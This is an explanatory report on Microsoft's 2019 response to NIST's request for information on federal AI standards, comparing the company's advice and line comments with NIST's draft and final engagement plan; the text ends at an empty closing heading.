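# Microsoft's 2019 response to NIST's request for information on federal AI standards

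## Why did NIST ask for advice on AI standards in 2019?

In February 2019, President Donald Trump ordered a plan for how federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory and part of the Department of Commerce, had until August to write it. On 1 May, NIST published a request for information, asking companies, researchers and the public how agencies should do this. The software company Microsoft (2019) answered on 7 June with an 18-page filing. It later sent 16 line-by-line comments on the draft plan that NIST released in July, and NIST submitted the final plan on 9 August.

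### Technical standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or processes, and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. The final plan, NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), uses essentially this definition, which comes from a joint guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A standard might fix the meaning of a term, the format in which two programs exchange data, the method for testing a system's accuracy, or the steps by which a company manages risk. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Practitioners call a standard horizontal if it applies across sectors, such as a shared vocabulary for machine learning, and vertical if it serves one sector or application,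 such as a test for software that reads medical scans.

Most American standards come from private organisations. A standards body convenes a committee of people from companies, universities and government agencies, who revise drafts until they broadly agree. Federal agencies usually contribute their requirements and some expertise, then cite the finished standard in regulations and purchases. In one count of 251 standards and specifications, from undated NIST slides, consortia had developed 112, consensus standards bodies 90, and individual companies 49. According to the same slides, more than 400 NIST staff took part in over 100 standards organisations.

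Two efforts to write AI standards were already under way. In October 2017 ISO and IEC set up a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), to write standards for use across industries. By Microsoft's count, 26 countries were participating in June 2019 and another 12 were observing. Yet SC 42 had published only three documents, all about big data, and its projects on AI terminology, bias and risk management were at an early stage. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also develops standards, had begun its P7000 series in 2016. That series, which covers ethical questions in system design such as transparency and algorithmic bias, was also still in development.

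In the filing, Microsoft described itself as a strong supporter of SC 42's creation and acknowledged that it had not been actively engaged in the IEEE projects. It was therefore not neutral between the two venues when it advised agencies on where to put their effort.

### Why a company cares which body writes a standard

The most obvious reason is market access, since a company that sells one product in many countries would rather meet one standard than a different one in each. Microsoft warned in the filing that conflicting or discriminatory national standards could disrupt growth. It was also thinking about compliance. Governments had introduced rules on cybersecurity, privacy and the movement of data over the previous decade, and a company can use a widely accepted standard to show a regulator or a customer that it meets them.

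Trade law gives international standards more influence over national rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers an agreement on technical barriers to trade, which restrains governments from using product rules to shut out foreign goods. Article 2.4, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires member governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations (compulsory product rules), even if the standards are still about to be completed. Governments are exempt where a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet a legitimate objective. A standards committee's text can therefore shape the law in many countries at once, and a company with engineers on the committee can influence that text and learn early what it will have to build.

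The equivalent within the United States is the White House Office of Management and Budget's policy on how agencies use standards. The current version, *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and procurement instead of standards written by the government for its own use, unless a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be impractical. An agency that chooses a government-unique standard instead must report its reasons through NIST. Wording agreed by a standards committee can therefore become a requirement for selling to the government.

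The circular also limits which bodies qualify. A voluntary consensus body must be open to interested parties and balanced so that no single interest dominates. It must give participants due process, including time to review drafts, and hear appeals on procedure. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. If a standard includes patented technology, the body's policies must provide for licences on non-discriminatory terms, either free or at a reasonable royalty. The choice of body therefore affects whose views are heard and what the standard may cost to implement. If no consensus standard is suitable, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider other widely used standards before writing their own, which could matter a good deal in a field as young as AI standardisation.

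The International Code Council, which develops building codes, says in *OMB Finalizes OMB A-119 Guidance* (2016) that the Reagan administration first issued the circular in the early 1980s and that Congress wrote its basic requirements into law in 1995. Microsoft's filing cites the 1998 text, which the 2016 revision had replaced, and its footnote uses the web address that NIST gave in the request. The error does little harm to Microsoft's argument, because the revision kept the preference for consensus standards.

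Competition over AI standards had changed. NIST observed in the plan that some governments manage standards work centrally and use it to support domestic industry, sometimes at the expense of an open market. It warned that AI standards written without enough American involvement could exclude or disadvantage US companies and federal agencies. Microsoft counted eight organisations developing AI standards in China, on subjects from algorithms to speech recognition.

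### What the executive order required

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* on 11 February 2019. It launched a federal strategy called the American AI Initiative and set out five principles, the second being that the United States must "drive development of appropriate technical standards". Under a later clause, those standards should minimise vulnerability to malicious attack and reflect federal priorities for innovation and public trust. The order also commits agencies to developing international standards that promote the same priorities.

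Section 6(d) turned this into an assignment. Within 180 days the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, had to issue a plan for federal engagement in developing technical standards and related tools, in support of "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The plan had to be consistent with Circular A-119 and to cover:

- the federal government's priority needs for standardisation in the development and deployment of AI;
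- the standards bodies in which agencies should seek membership, with the goal of establishing or supporting US technical leadership;
- the opportunities for US leadership in AI standardisation, and the challenges to it.

NIST finished one day before the 180-day deadline of 10 August. Trump had asked it for a plan of engagement, not a set of standards. But the White House treated standards as part of the same problem as regulation. It put the assignment under the heading "Guidance for Regulation of AI Applications", next to an instruction that the budget office write a memorandum, also within 180 days, on how agencies should approach the regulation of AI.

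NIST had a legal and a practical reason to ask outsiders for help. Section 6(d) called for consultation with the private sector, academia, non-governmental organisations and other stakeholders, as appropriate. NIST also noted in the Federal Register (2019) that the private sector leads the voluntary process that produces most standards. Companies and standards bodies therefore had much of the knowledge about which AI standards existed, which were coming and which were missing.

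### The request and its eighteen topics

NIST sorted its questions into three groups. Topics 1 to 8 covered the state of the field. NIST asked which AI standards and tools existed or were in development, who was producing them, and whether they were arriving in time. It also asked whether sectors with particular needs were writing their own standards or would rely on cross-sector ones, and what was needed to advance qualities such as accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness.

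Topics 9 to 12 concerned American leadership. NIST asked how urgent the need for standards was, where the United States led and lagged, and what effective leadership would look like. The last question was sensible because the order used the word "leadership" freely without defining it.

The remaining six topics, 13 to 18, were about the government's role. NIST asked what agencies needed that the rest of the economy did not, whether they should give priority to horizontal or vertical standards, and which past cases of federal involvement could serve as models. Topic 16 was the boldest, since NIST invited comment on whether the existing approach, with its emphasis on private sector leadership, was adequate. The order required NIST to stay consistent with Circular A-119, which limited how far it could have acted if respondents had said no.

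NIST let respondents define "standards" as they wished, provided they made their meaning clear. The "related tools" in the request included test software, use cases, reference datasets and training programmes. NIST also promised to post all relevant comments without redaction, which is why Microsoft's filing is public.

The original deadline for comments was 31 May. Several parties asked for more time, and NIST extended the deadline to 10 June in *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), a notice published on 4 June, after the first deadline had passed. Microsoft and most of its large competitors used the extra time. *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) lists IBM's response on 4 June, Microsoft's on 7 June, and those from Google, Amazon, Intel, Nvidia and OpenAI on 10 June. Other respondents included the American Medical Association's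 physician and student members, Bank of America, the World Institute on Disability, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and private individuals. NIST counted 97 comments in total.

### The workshop of 30 May

While the comments were coming in, NIST held a one-day workshop at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. About 215 people attended in person and 210 more followed the webcast. The agency had prepared a document for them to react to, NIST's *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019), dated 24 May, and wanted an annotated version by the end of the day. Slides from NIST (2019), dated 4 June, reduce the agenda to blunt questions, including "What do we really need the most that we don't yet have?"

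NIST's draft agenda, *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards Workshop* (2019), lists three speakers on the opening panel: Jason Matusow, general manager of Microsoft's Corporate Standards Group, who also signed the filing; Lynne Parker, assistant director for AI at the White House's science and technology office; and Anthony Robbins, Nvidia's vice president for the North American public sector. Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation moderated. The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that organised the session with NIST. C-SPAN broadcast the session, according to ITIF's *What’s Next in Standards Setting for AI* (2019). Officials from the Department of Transportation, the Food and Drug Administration and the health department spoke on the afternoon panel, which covered agencies' own needs.

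The Nextgov article *Developing Standards For AI Won’t Go Like Past Technologies* (2019) reports much of what Parker and Matusow said. Parker was concerned about international competition. She argued that American companies had produced most of the inventions in earlier waves of computing and so had filled most of the seats in standards meetings. In her view, the country could not assume this would keep working in its favour. She wanted to keep the open, voluntary, consensus-driven process, but thought the United States now had to be "more intentionally proactive" in promoting it.

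Matusow agreed that the landscape had changed. He expected open source software and a global market in ideas to make technology advance much faster than before. He thought influence would go to the engineers and contributors who brought innovations and ideas, and who made the technology transparent enough for others to build policy on it. He was more relaxed about the race than Parker, and did not think the danger was that other nations would win by standardising first. His view also suits a company with many engineers to contribute, but it could still be right.

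He spent much of his time on ethics. He said that an engineer asked about deontological or utilitarian ethics will "look at you really blankly", never having studied the subject. Engineers could build statistical models to track bias in how a system's data is collected and categorised, but he thought questions such as what counts as fair had to start with trained ethicists. He also did not believe that a committee could settle those questions for the whole world: "it's not some magical standard that gets written that defines ethics". He said the French, the Saudis and the Australians would see ethics differently, and everybody would ignore a standard that exported one country's ethics. He thought good engineering practice could be shared between countries and help people apply strong ethics wherever they are.

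An attendee from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which develops standards for libraries and publishing, thought the panel matched a political climate of "low-to-no regulation", with every speaker hoping to balance standards against innovation. The breakout sessions were livelier, and their main point of agreement was a strong desire for government agencies to develop ethical standards and tie them to the technical ones, so that technical details would not undermine the ethics. Circular A-119 offered little help with this because its definition of a standard excludes institutional codes of ethics.

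Microsoft repeated Matusow's position in its filing eight days later. It wrote that society and government must define norms through principles, laws and policy, and that data scientists and engineers "should not define these norms for the world". Standards, it said, then help industry put the norms into practice.

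## What did Microsoft urge NIST to do?

Microsoft urged NIST to join existing AI standards projects rather than start rival ones. This advice and most of the company's specific requests depend on a longer argument about what standards can do.

### Law first, then standards

Microsoft saw standards as a way to put society's norms into practice, so it wanted any work on AI standards to take account of existing law, which it thought could deal with most of the issues AI raises. Laws against predatory home loans still bind a lender that uses an AI model, and medical regulations still bind a doctor who does. Microsoft said policymakers should consider new guidance only where AI raised a concern that existing law did not cover, and should consult industry and academics when they did. The two examples are reasonable, but they show only that the law still applies. A regulator who suspects discrimination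 has to find out why the model refused the loan, and Microsoft conceded later in the filing that useful explanations of a model's behaviour can be hard to produce.

Microsoft also described standards as one tool among several, along with open source software, codes of conduct, operational guidelines and self-attestation, in which a company declares its own compliance. It asked NIST to choose among them based on the outcome NIST wanted.

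### Three kinds of standard, and when to write them

Microsoft sorted standards by what they do:

- Foundational standards establish shared concepts, including terminology, use cases and reference architectures (general descriptions of a system's parts and how they fit together).
- Technical interoperability standards set the formats, protocols or interfaces that let different systems communicate.
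- Management standards set out how an organisation should govern and run its work, with controls (specific measures that somebody can check) to demonstrate good practice or compliance with regulations.

Microsoft considered foundational standards urgent but thought interoperability standards could wait, because a committee that fixes an interface too early in a technology's life risks creating "innovation dead-zones". It also thought that open source software now served much of the same purpose. Suppose two companies want a model trained with one toolkit to run on another. A committee can write a specification for the file format, which each company then implements, or developers can publish shared code that both companies use. Microsoft cited the Khronos Group's NNEF, which began with a specification, as an example of the first approach, and ONNX, a format developed as a community project,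 as an example of the second.

Open source projects don't need to have the balanced membership or appeals process that Circular A-119 calls for in a standards body, so an agency that endorsed a project could be endorsing the choices of a few developers. Microsoft partly anticipated this problem, advising NIST never to recommend a single project and to state the performance or outcome it needed so that any suitable project could qualify. In the circular, the Office of Management and Budget similarly tells agencies to prefer standards that specify results over those that specify methods.

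Microsoft thought AI standardisation had an essential role in showing customers and regulators that a company has managed its risks responsibly, which shared code cannot do. The filing is mostly about standards that help establish trust and accountability.

Microsoft was much less enthusiastic about vertical standards, which apply to a single sector. It said devoting significant resources to them was premature, and wanted them only where a market or regulatory need existed and people had enough experience of implementation. It suggested that committees could later tailor the horizontal standards to each industry. Yet its examples of useful sector work included a health group at the International Telecommunication Union, which had been developing ways to assess AI for diagnosis and triage since July 2018, before any horizontal baseline existed. Microsoft also accepted that the right criteria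 for evaluating a system may vary by industry. A shared vocabulary gives a hospital little help in deciding how many missed tumours are too many. However, a company that sells to every industry can meet one general standard more cheaply than a dozen specialised ones.

Microsoft (2018) had taken many of the same positions the previous October, four months before the executive order, in comments on the government's AI research plan. It backed SC 42, argued that interoperability standards should wait and suggested open source as a more flexible alternative. It was also more direct about regulation, warning that a lack of foundational work might lead to regulatory approaches that impede innovation.

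### Principles and existing bodies

Microsoft set three priorities for the government. The first was a commitment to high-level principles for AI, which Microsoft wanted NIST to recognise in its work on standards and tools. The United States had adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in May 2019. Those principles call for AI that supports inclusive growth and well-being, respects human rights and the rule of law, and works securely and safely. Under them, people should be able to understand and challenge AI's outcomes, and the organisations responsible should be accountable. Microsoft also listed its own six principles: fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability.

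The government could easily grant this request, since it had already signed up and Microsoft did not say what further commitment would involve. The request does follow from the argument about law, because somebody has to state the norms before a standard can help to implement them. But a principle that AI should treat all people fairly does not define fairness. If legislators do not define it, the people writing the management standard may have to, and Microsoft did not want engineers setting norms.

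Microsoft's second priority was for NIST to work in existing standards bodies and avoid "becoming a standards-setting organization". It urged NIST to concentrate first on SC 42's foundational standards, reviewing the drafts for quality and usability. Microsoft said the United States should then adopt the finished texts as American National Standards, a status granted through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates US standards work. It wanted these standards to be the baseline for policies on the government's own use of AI and for any industrial policy or regulation of AI in the US market.

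That last request asked the government to plan around standards that had not yet been agreed. Microsoft expected SC 42 to complete its foundational standards that autumn. In March, the committee's chair, Diab (2019), had reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that both standards, one on concepts and terminology and one on machine learning systems, were still working drafts. The content of a terminology standard matters because if a regulation adopts its definition of an AI system, that definition determines which products the regulation covers.

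### Who should run the gap analysis?

Microsoft also wanted NIST to lead a gap analysis, a review of existing and planned standards to find what is missing. It gave two different accounts of where this should happen. In its summary, Microsoft said NIST had the opportunity to "independently assemble stakeholders" from government, universities and industry to produce the analysis. In its detailed recommendations, it said NIST should lead the work within SC 42 "rather than as a standalone NIST effort".

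NIST could combine an independent review with one in SC 42 by consulting Americans first and then taking the results to SC 42, though Microsoft did not propose that sequence. SC 42's members are countries, represented by their national standards bodies, and ANSI holds the American seat, so NIST could not run a review there on its own authority. It would need the co-operation of other members, including China, and might find it awkward to discuss American industry's weaknesses with them. An independent review would be quicker to organise and could cover IEEE and other bodies on equal terms, but nobody outside the United States would be obliged to act on it.

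Microsoft supported its case for working internationally by asserting that countries with top-down systems, in which a government mandates specific standards, "have tended to fall behind in industry competitiveness". The filing has 61 footnotes but cites no source for this claim, and it names no country or industry. Elsewhere, Microsoft wrote that the Chinese government encouraged standards work to promote the country's AI industry, but did not suggest that China was falling behind. The claim may be true of some industries, but testing it would mean separating the effect of standards policy from the effects of wealth, research and market size. Microsoft's trade argument, about the cost of conflicting national standards, is stronger and does not depend on this claim.

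### What Circular A-119 did and did not support

Microsoft cited Circular A-119 for legal support but quoted the 1998 text, which had been superseded. Its main quotation matches the version in the Federal Register (1998). On two other points, neither version of the circular supports Microsoft as strongly as the company implied.

| Question | 1998 circular | Microsoft's filing | 2016 circular |
|---|---|---|---|
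| A standards body will probably finish a suitable standard in time. What should an agency do? | Take part, and not develop a government-unique standard | Quotes the 1998 rule | Take part or at least monitor the work, and not develop its own standard |
| Should agencies prefer international standards to domestic ones? | No preference, but agencies should consider international standards | Agencies should consider international standards "rather than domestic standards" | International status is one factor in the choice |
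| What if no suitable consensus standard exists? | The agency may use a government-unique standard | Not discussed | The agency may use another suitable standard, develop its own or ask a standards body to write one |

The revision matters most to Microsoft's call for NIST to be active, because under the 2016 wording an agency could follow SC 42's work without taking part and still comply. The rule for cases where no standard exists was also relevant in 2019, when SC 42 had published nothing on AI itself. NIST's freedom to write something of its own therefore depended partly on whether SC 42 was likely to deliver in time, and Microsoft was most optimistic about that.

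The circular also did not favour SC 42 over IEEE. The Office of Management and Budget notes that the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade contains no list of international standards bodies. A standard may count as international if its developers followed principles that a WTO committee adopted in 2000. Microsoft listed IEEE's P7000 series under international standards. It could still prefer SC 42 on the merits, but it did not directly compare the two bodies in its filing.

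### Nine areas for a gap analysis

Microsoft named nine subjects for the review, with risk management at the centre. The other eight were the AI lifecycle, governance, cybersecurity, privacy, intelligibility, bias and fairness, data quality, and data sharing.

Microsoft used "risk management" to mean a preventive process for finding and reducing risks throughout a product's life. It considered this process especially suited to new technologies, where more is unknown than known. For AI, it wanted the process to cover fairness, transparency, robustness and safety as well as security and privacy, and to consider harm to suppliers, users and society, not only to the company doing the assessment. This definition is demanding because a system can be profitable and legally safe for its owner while treating some of its users badly.

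Microsoft envisioned a controls-based standard that would bring the other subjects together. It said any such standard should be developed by an international body, and "not as a standalone NIST activity". SC 42 had already approved a project on AI risk management, which according to Diab would build on ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on managing risk. But one of Microsoft's two models for a good risk framework was NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework, and Microsoft credited that work with helping to establish NIST's credibility. It did not explain why NIST should not also lead on AI risk. When NIST later began a voluntary AI risk framework, Microsoft (2021) supported the effort.

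The AI lifecycle is the sequence of stages from a system's conception through its use. Microsoft called it the "underlying backbone" for applying risk management. Under this approach, a company identifies a risk, chooses a measure to reduce it, and assigns both to the stages where they arise. Microsoft did not list the stages or work through an example.

Suppose a hypothetical lender tests a new model on past borrowers who repaid their loans. The model would have refused 80 of the 1,000 borrowers in a larger group (8%) and 10 of the 50 in a smaller one (20%). A lender using this model might turn away creditworthy people in the smaller group more often.

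The lender found the problem during testing, but part of the remedy lies in data collection. With only 50 people in the sample, the smaller group's true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, so the lender needs more records before it can judge the model. At the design stage, it might change the variables the model uses. Before release, it could set a maximum acceptable gap between the groups. After release, staff could review borderline refusals and repeat the test every quarter. An auditor could then check whether each measure was carried out at the stage when it was due.

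Intelligibility, which Microsoft also called explainability, is the extent to which people can understand how an AI system behaves. Microsoft considered it important wherever AI helps make decisions that affect people's lives. Microsoft rejected a "one-size-fits-all" approach because the right explanation depends on the setting and on why someone needs it. Someone denied a loan may want to know what to change before applying again, while an engineer looking for a fault may need to examine the training data or one component of the system.

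Some evidence supported this caution. In its comments the previous year, Microsoft had cited early experiments in which design choices commonly thought to make a system easier to understand had no appreciable effect on people's results. In some settings, showing people a model's internal workings overloaded them with information and kept them from noticing its mistakes. Requiring companies to disclose how a model works could therefore make oversight worse. Microsoft asked NIST to support new methods and to take part in research on whether people understand the systems. It also said that high-risk systems should be explainable, which is hard to enforce while the methods remain unsettled.

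Microsoft argued that no one can guarantee that a system is fair or remove all bias from it. Training data may reflect prejudice in society, or developers may build in their own assumptions, knowingly or not. A system can also treat a group badly because the data include too few of its members, as in the lending example. These causes can overlap and are hard to tell apart, but they need different remedies. Collecting more data helps when a group has too few records, but a system trained on more records of prejudiced decisions will still reproduce the prejudice.

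Microsoft opposed rigid requirements to use particular tools or metrics. It wanted NIST to support research on detecting and reducing bias, document good organisational practice, and contribute to SC 42's technical report on bias. According to Diab, the committee had begun looking for an editor for that report only in February.

An example from lending supports Microsoft's objection to a single metric. If two groups repay their loans at different rates, even a model that makes no mistakes will approve them at different rates, so it would pass a test of accuracy but fail a test of equal approvals. The objection is weaker against requiring companies to report a common set of measurements. Without that requirement, each company can publish the metric on which it looks best, and a regulator cannot compare the companies.

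Microsoft treated the other five areas more briefly:

- A governance standard could cover an organisation's strategic decisions, its dealings with stakeholders and its appetite for risk.
- On cybersecurity, Microsoft suggested that NIST review existing standards for AI, as it had for the Internet of Things. The risks included manipulation of outside datasets.
- On privacy, Microsoft called the European Union's data protection law one potential roadmap. It wanted incentives for removing identifying details from data, and penalties for restoring them.
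- Data quality called for better ways to describe datasets, including whom the data represent and how somebody collected them.
- On data sharing, Microsoft asked NIST to consider supplying reference datasets on which others could test models for reliability or bias.

### Tools, and Microsoft's own interests

As its third priority, Microsoft urged NIST to do more on tools and best practices, particularly for AI in government services. It proposed that NIST work with agencies to identify what they needed before adopting AI. It pointed to a Department of Homeland Security pilot that used AI to detect malicious activity on networks, and to a bill before Congress that would require agencies to write governance plans for AI. Once the foundational standards were in place, NIST could supply special datasets, methods for testing reliability and a catalogue of reliability and fairness tools.

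This was the least contentious part of the advice and the part best suited to a measurement laboratory. It also suited Microsoft, which described itself in the filing as a leading supplier of AI. Clearer practices would make it easier for agencies to buy AI products, and a government catalogue of fairness tools could bring wider attention to Microsoft's own. The company listed eight of its tools and publications, including software for interpreting models, a library for fairer classification and a template for documenting datasets. There was nothing improper in this, since NIST had asked about tools and Microsoft labelled the list as its own, but the list was not a survey of the field.

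Microsoft's interest in SC 42 was less visible, because the company disclosed its support for the committee but did not describe any role its staff had in drafting its standards. Diab lists Milan Patel as editor of the machine learning standard, one of the two foundational texts that Microsoft wanted as a baseline for US policy. Biographies from a later ISO/IEC workshop identify Patel as Microsoft's National Standards Officer and chair of the British committee that mirrors SC 42. They give no start date for the Microsoft job, so Patel may not have held it in 2019.

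## How far did NIST's August 2019 plan follow Microsoft's advice?

NIST shared Microsoft's general approach of relying on existing standards bodies and supporting research and tools, but it declined the company's most specific request, that agencies concentrate on SC 42. Microsoft had more success with its comments on the July draft. The final plan contains close versions of six of the 16, some almost word for word.

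### What NIST recommended

NIST released the draft on 2 July, took comments until 19 July and submitted the final plan three weeks later. In it, NIST made four recommendations to the federal government:

- Improve agencies' knowledge of AI standards and coordinate their work. An interagency subcommittee on AI should appoint a standards coordinator, and agencies should train staff for standards work and offer them a career path.
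- Support research on how to build trustworthiness into standards, including metrics, datasets and ways of managing risk.
- Expand partnerships with the private sector, increase participation in "targeted venues" for standards work, and make more government data available.
- Promote American priorities for AI standards abroad, exchange information with "like-minded countries", and track the strategies of foreign governments.

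NIST also described four levels of involvement. An agency can monitor a standards project, participate by commenting on drafts, influence it by working closely with the main players, or lead it, for example by editing the standard. NIST left the choice to agencies, so an agency that only monitored SC 42 would still be following the plan.

Microsoft and NIST each listed nine areas of work, and both lists include data and risk management. They disagreed about how ready risk management was for standardisation. Microsoft had put it at the centre of its gap analysis, but NIST thought standards for risk management, safety and some aspects of trustworthiness were at an early stage and needed more research first. NIST considered terminology, data, metrics and performance testing readier, which fits Microsoft's advice to start with the foundations.

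### Where NIST and Microsoft agreed

NIST wrote that agencies should use appropriate standards where they exist and help develop them where they don't. It did not propose to write AI standards itself. Microsoft had asked for exactly this approach, but Circular A-119 already required nearly the same thing, so NIST would probably have taken this position without Microsoft's filing.

Part of NIST's wording on existing standards matches a submission from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2019), a trade association that then represented over 65 technology companies. ITI told NIST on 5 June that industry had broadly adopted many data standards, which "can be used or evolved within the new context of AI solutions". NIST used the same words in its July draft and final plan, but applied them to standards in general. No wording from Microsoft's filing reappears so exactly. The closest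 parallel is NIST's description of standards as "one tool" for implementing policies and principles, since Microsoft had described them as one tool among many.

NIST and Microsoft both warned that premature standards can hold back innovation. NIST also warned that late standards may fail to win acceptance because companies with established products have already built up infrastructure and market power. Microsoft did not discuss that risk.

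NIST devoted a good deal of the plan to tools, including test datasets, benchmarks, testbeds and methods for auditing a system's output. Microsoft had asked for more of this work, as had Google in *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019). NIST may not have needed much persuading, because it had run the Text Retrieval Conference since 1992. The conference supplies shared data for evaluating search systems, and more than 250 groups had taken part.

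On principles, NIST moved towards Microsoft's position between the draft and the final plan. In the July draft, NIST noted only that organisations such as the OECD were developing AI principles. In the August plan, it wrote that "standards flow from principles" and that a first step towards standardisation would be to agree broadly on a core set of them. Microsoft had argued for the same order in June, but NIST already had that filing when it wrote the draft, and Microsoft did not ask for this sentence in any of its 16 later comments. Another party's comment, or NIST's own reconsideration, may better explain the change. Taken literally, the sentence also suggests a slower timetable than Microsoft wanted, since the company hoped SC 42's foundational standards would be finished that autumn.

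### Gap analysis and sector standards

Microsoft wanted NIST to lead a single gap analysis, but NIST told each agency to conduct its own, as the third of five practical steps. This makes some sense because a transport regulator and a tax office need different things from AI. But it risks duplication, and a single agency would have little reason to look for gaps that matter mainly to industry. The standards coordinator would analyse whether current standards work met federal needs, which is narrower than the review Microsoft proposed. The July draft had already assigned gap analysis to the agencies, and Microsoft did not object in its line comments.

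NIST was also more favourable to vertical standards than Microsoft, which had called significant spending on them premature. NIST's list of characteristics that deserved priority included both application across sectors and a focus on particular sectors, "especially where there are specific risks and impacts". In the final plan, it also gave the coordinator the task of gathering information on which horizontal or vertical areas should have priority.

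Other companies were closer to NIST on this point. Google suggested that NIST could define the general forms and levels of explainability, while agencies or other bodies with sector expertise decided which form suited a particular use. Ferguson (2019), commenting on the draft on behalf of the health company Kaiser Permanente, asked NIST to state that AI needed both kinds of standard, and gave health care as an example. Hospitals and their suppliers have more to gain from a medical standard than a general software company does.

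### Why NIST did not choose SC 42

In the final plan, NIST wrote that it "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO", or standards body. The draft had not singled one out either, but the explicit statement was new. NIST explained that federal policy lets each agency decide where to participate according to its needs, and that both old and new organisations keep starting projects in a fast-moving field.

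This was a clear departure from what Microsoft had asked for in June. Other industry submissions were less committed to the committee:

- ITI called SC 42 the primary committee for foundational AI standards and recommended that NIST work in established international bodies. But it cautioned the government against designating where anyone should develop AI standards, because it thought industry was best placed to decide.
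- Google named ISO, IEEE "and others" as places where NIST should be active, without mentioning SC 42.
- BSA (2019), a software trade association that counted Microsoft among its members, asked for strong American participation across the range of international bodies.

NIST's refusal to choose therefore suited much of the industry, and it fits ITI's caution especially well. Microsoft may even have helped to undermine its own request to put one ISO and IEC committee first. In the first of its line comments, it objected that NIST seemed to equate standards with those of ISO and IEC, and said the United States had long supported "a rich diversity of standardization types". That is hard to dispute, but it fits poorly with the request.

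The executive order required NIST to identify the standards bodies that agencies should seek to join. NIST reprinted this requirement in the plan but met it only loosely. An appendix describes AI projects at ISO and IEC, IEEE, ASTM, the International Telecommunication Union and several other organisations, listing SC 42 first. NIST described these as examples drawn from comments and discussions, and referred agencies to them for help in deciding where to participate.

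NIST's directory of organisations working on AI does not show an agency which ones to join. The order did not require NIST to rank them, and it did require consistency with Circular A-119, under which agencies make their own decisions. But NIST could have recommended several bodies without favouring one. In July, BSA (2019) had asked for a roadmap showing how the government would engage with ISO, IEEE and others, and NIST did not provide one.

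### What happened to Microsoft's 16 comments

Microsoft's second submission, *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), was much more practical than its first. Each request refers to a numbered line or a footnote in the draft. The table compares the requests with both versions of the plan. "Close" means that NIST adopted the substance and usually some of the wording, and "partial" means that it made a related change but left out part of the request.

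| No. | Microsoft's request | NIST's July draft | NIST's final plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise many kinds of standards organisation | Only the ISO/IEC definition | Adds "a broad spectrum of formality, structure and approach" | Close |
| 2 | Recognise technology standards that already apply to AI | No such passage in the section on needs | Adds one, with data formats and cybersecurity among the examples | Close |
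| 3 | Separate engineering from ethics, and credit existing governance standards | Ethics, governance and privacy are "additional" standards | They become "non-technical" standards, with a new passage on governance | Close |
| 4 | Clarify the list of tools, which began with standards | "Data standards and data sets" | "Data sets" | Partial |
| 5 | Cite ISO/IEC 27018 and 27701 on privacy | Cites IEEE's P7000 series | Cites both, and ISO/IEC 29101 | Close |
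| 6 | Standardise descriptions of data, not datasets | "Data sets in standardized formats" | Same phrase | None |
| 7 | Add a footnote on SC 42's use cases | No footnote | No footnote | None |
| 8 | Leave legal and ethical questions to specialists | No such statement | "specialists trained in law and ethics" | Close |
| 9 | Consider whether fixed metrics may slow innovation | No warning | No warning | None |
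| 10 | Note that buyers may find no finished standards | No such note | No such note | None |
| 11 | Distinguish standards work from making law and policy | Lists policy under "standards actions" | Moves the list to the introduction, without explaining the roles | Partial |
| 12 | Include interoperability as well as trustworthy AI | "trustworthy AI" | "reliable, robust, and trustworthy AI" | None |
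| 13 | Help develop quantifiable metrics, and consider benchmark datasets | "Develop metrics" | "Develop metrics and data sets" | Partial |
| 14 | Name NIST as a lead on risk research and contribute the findings internationally | Research to inform risk management | Research to inform "standardization of risk management", with no new lead | Partial |
| 15 | "Lead or participate in" open source work, and respect trade law | "Lead" | "Advance", with no trade warning | Partial |
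| 16 | Remove "for AI standardization" from an appendix title | "Related Tools for AI Standardization" | "AI-Related Tools" | Close |

By this count, the final plan closely matched six of Microsoft's comments, partly matched five and did not match the other five. The boundaries between these groups are debatable. On comment 12, for example, NIST broadened the wording, but it used the executive order's phrase throughout the final plan and did not add interoperability to the sentence that Microsoft had criticised.

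Most of the successful comments called for easy changes, such as renaming an appendix or citing two more privacy standards. However, comments 3 and 8 related to the ethical standards that breakout groups at the May workshop had reportedly wanted from agencies. In the final plan, NIST distinguished technical from non-technical standards and wrote that technical standards could not address every ethical issue. That was close to Jason Matusow's position at the workshop.

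NIST did not fully accept the division of labour that Microsoft wanted, though. Microsoft argued that engineers working on technical standards should not have to deal with legal and ethical questions, which belonged to "the right constituencies". NIST agreed that specialists should consider these questions, but it also wanted ethicists, lawyers and economists to take part when committees wrote AI standards. A committee could do what NIST wanted by including an ethicist, but that would not keep ethics out of the standard.

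Two of the unsuccessful requests were more substantial. Microsoft warned that metrics written into a standard stay fixed while the technology changes, which could unintentionally harm American competitiveness. NIST said in the plan that standards needed regular updates, but it had already said so in the draft and did not connect this to metrics.

The other concerned open source software. A government that required companies to use a particular open source project could exclude foreign competitors as effectively as it could with a discriminatory national standard. Microsoft wanted NIST to acknowledge that WTO principles should apply when open source work affects market access. NIST warned in both versions against standards that act as trade barriers, but did not extend the warning to open source projects.

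### Did these changes come from Microsoft?

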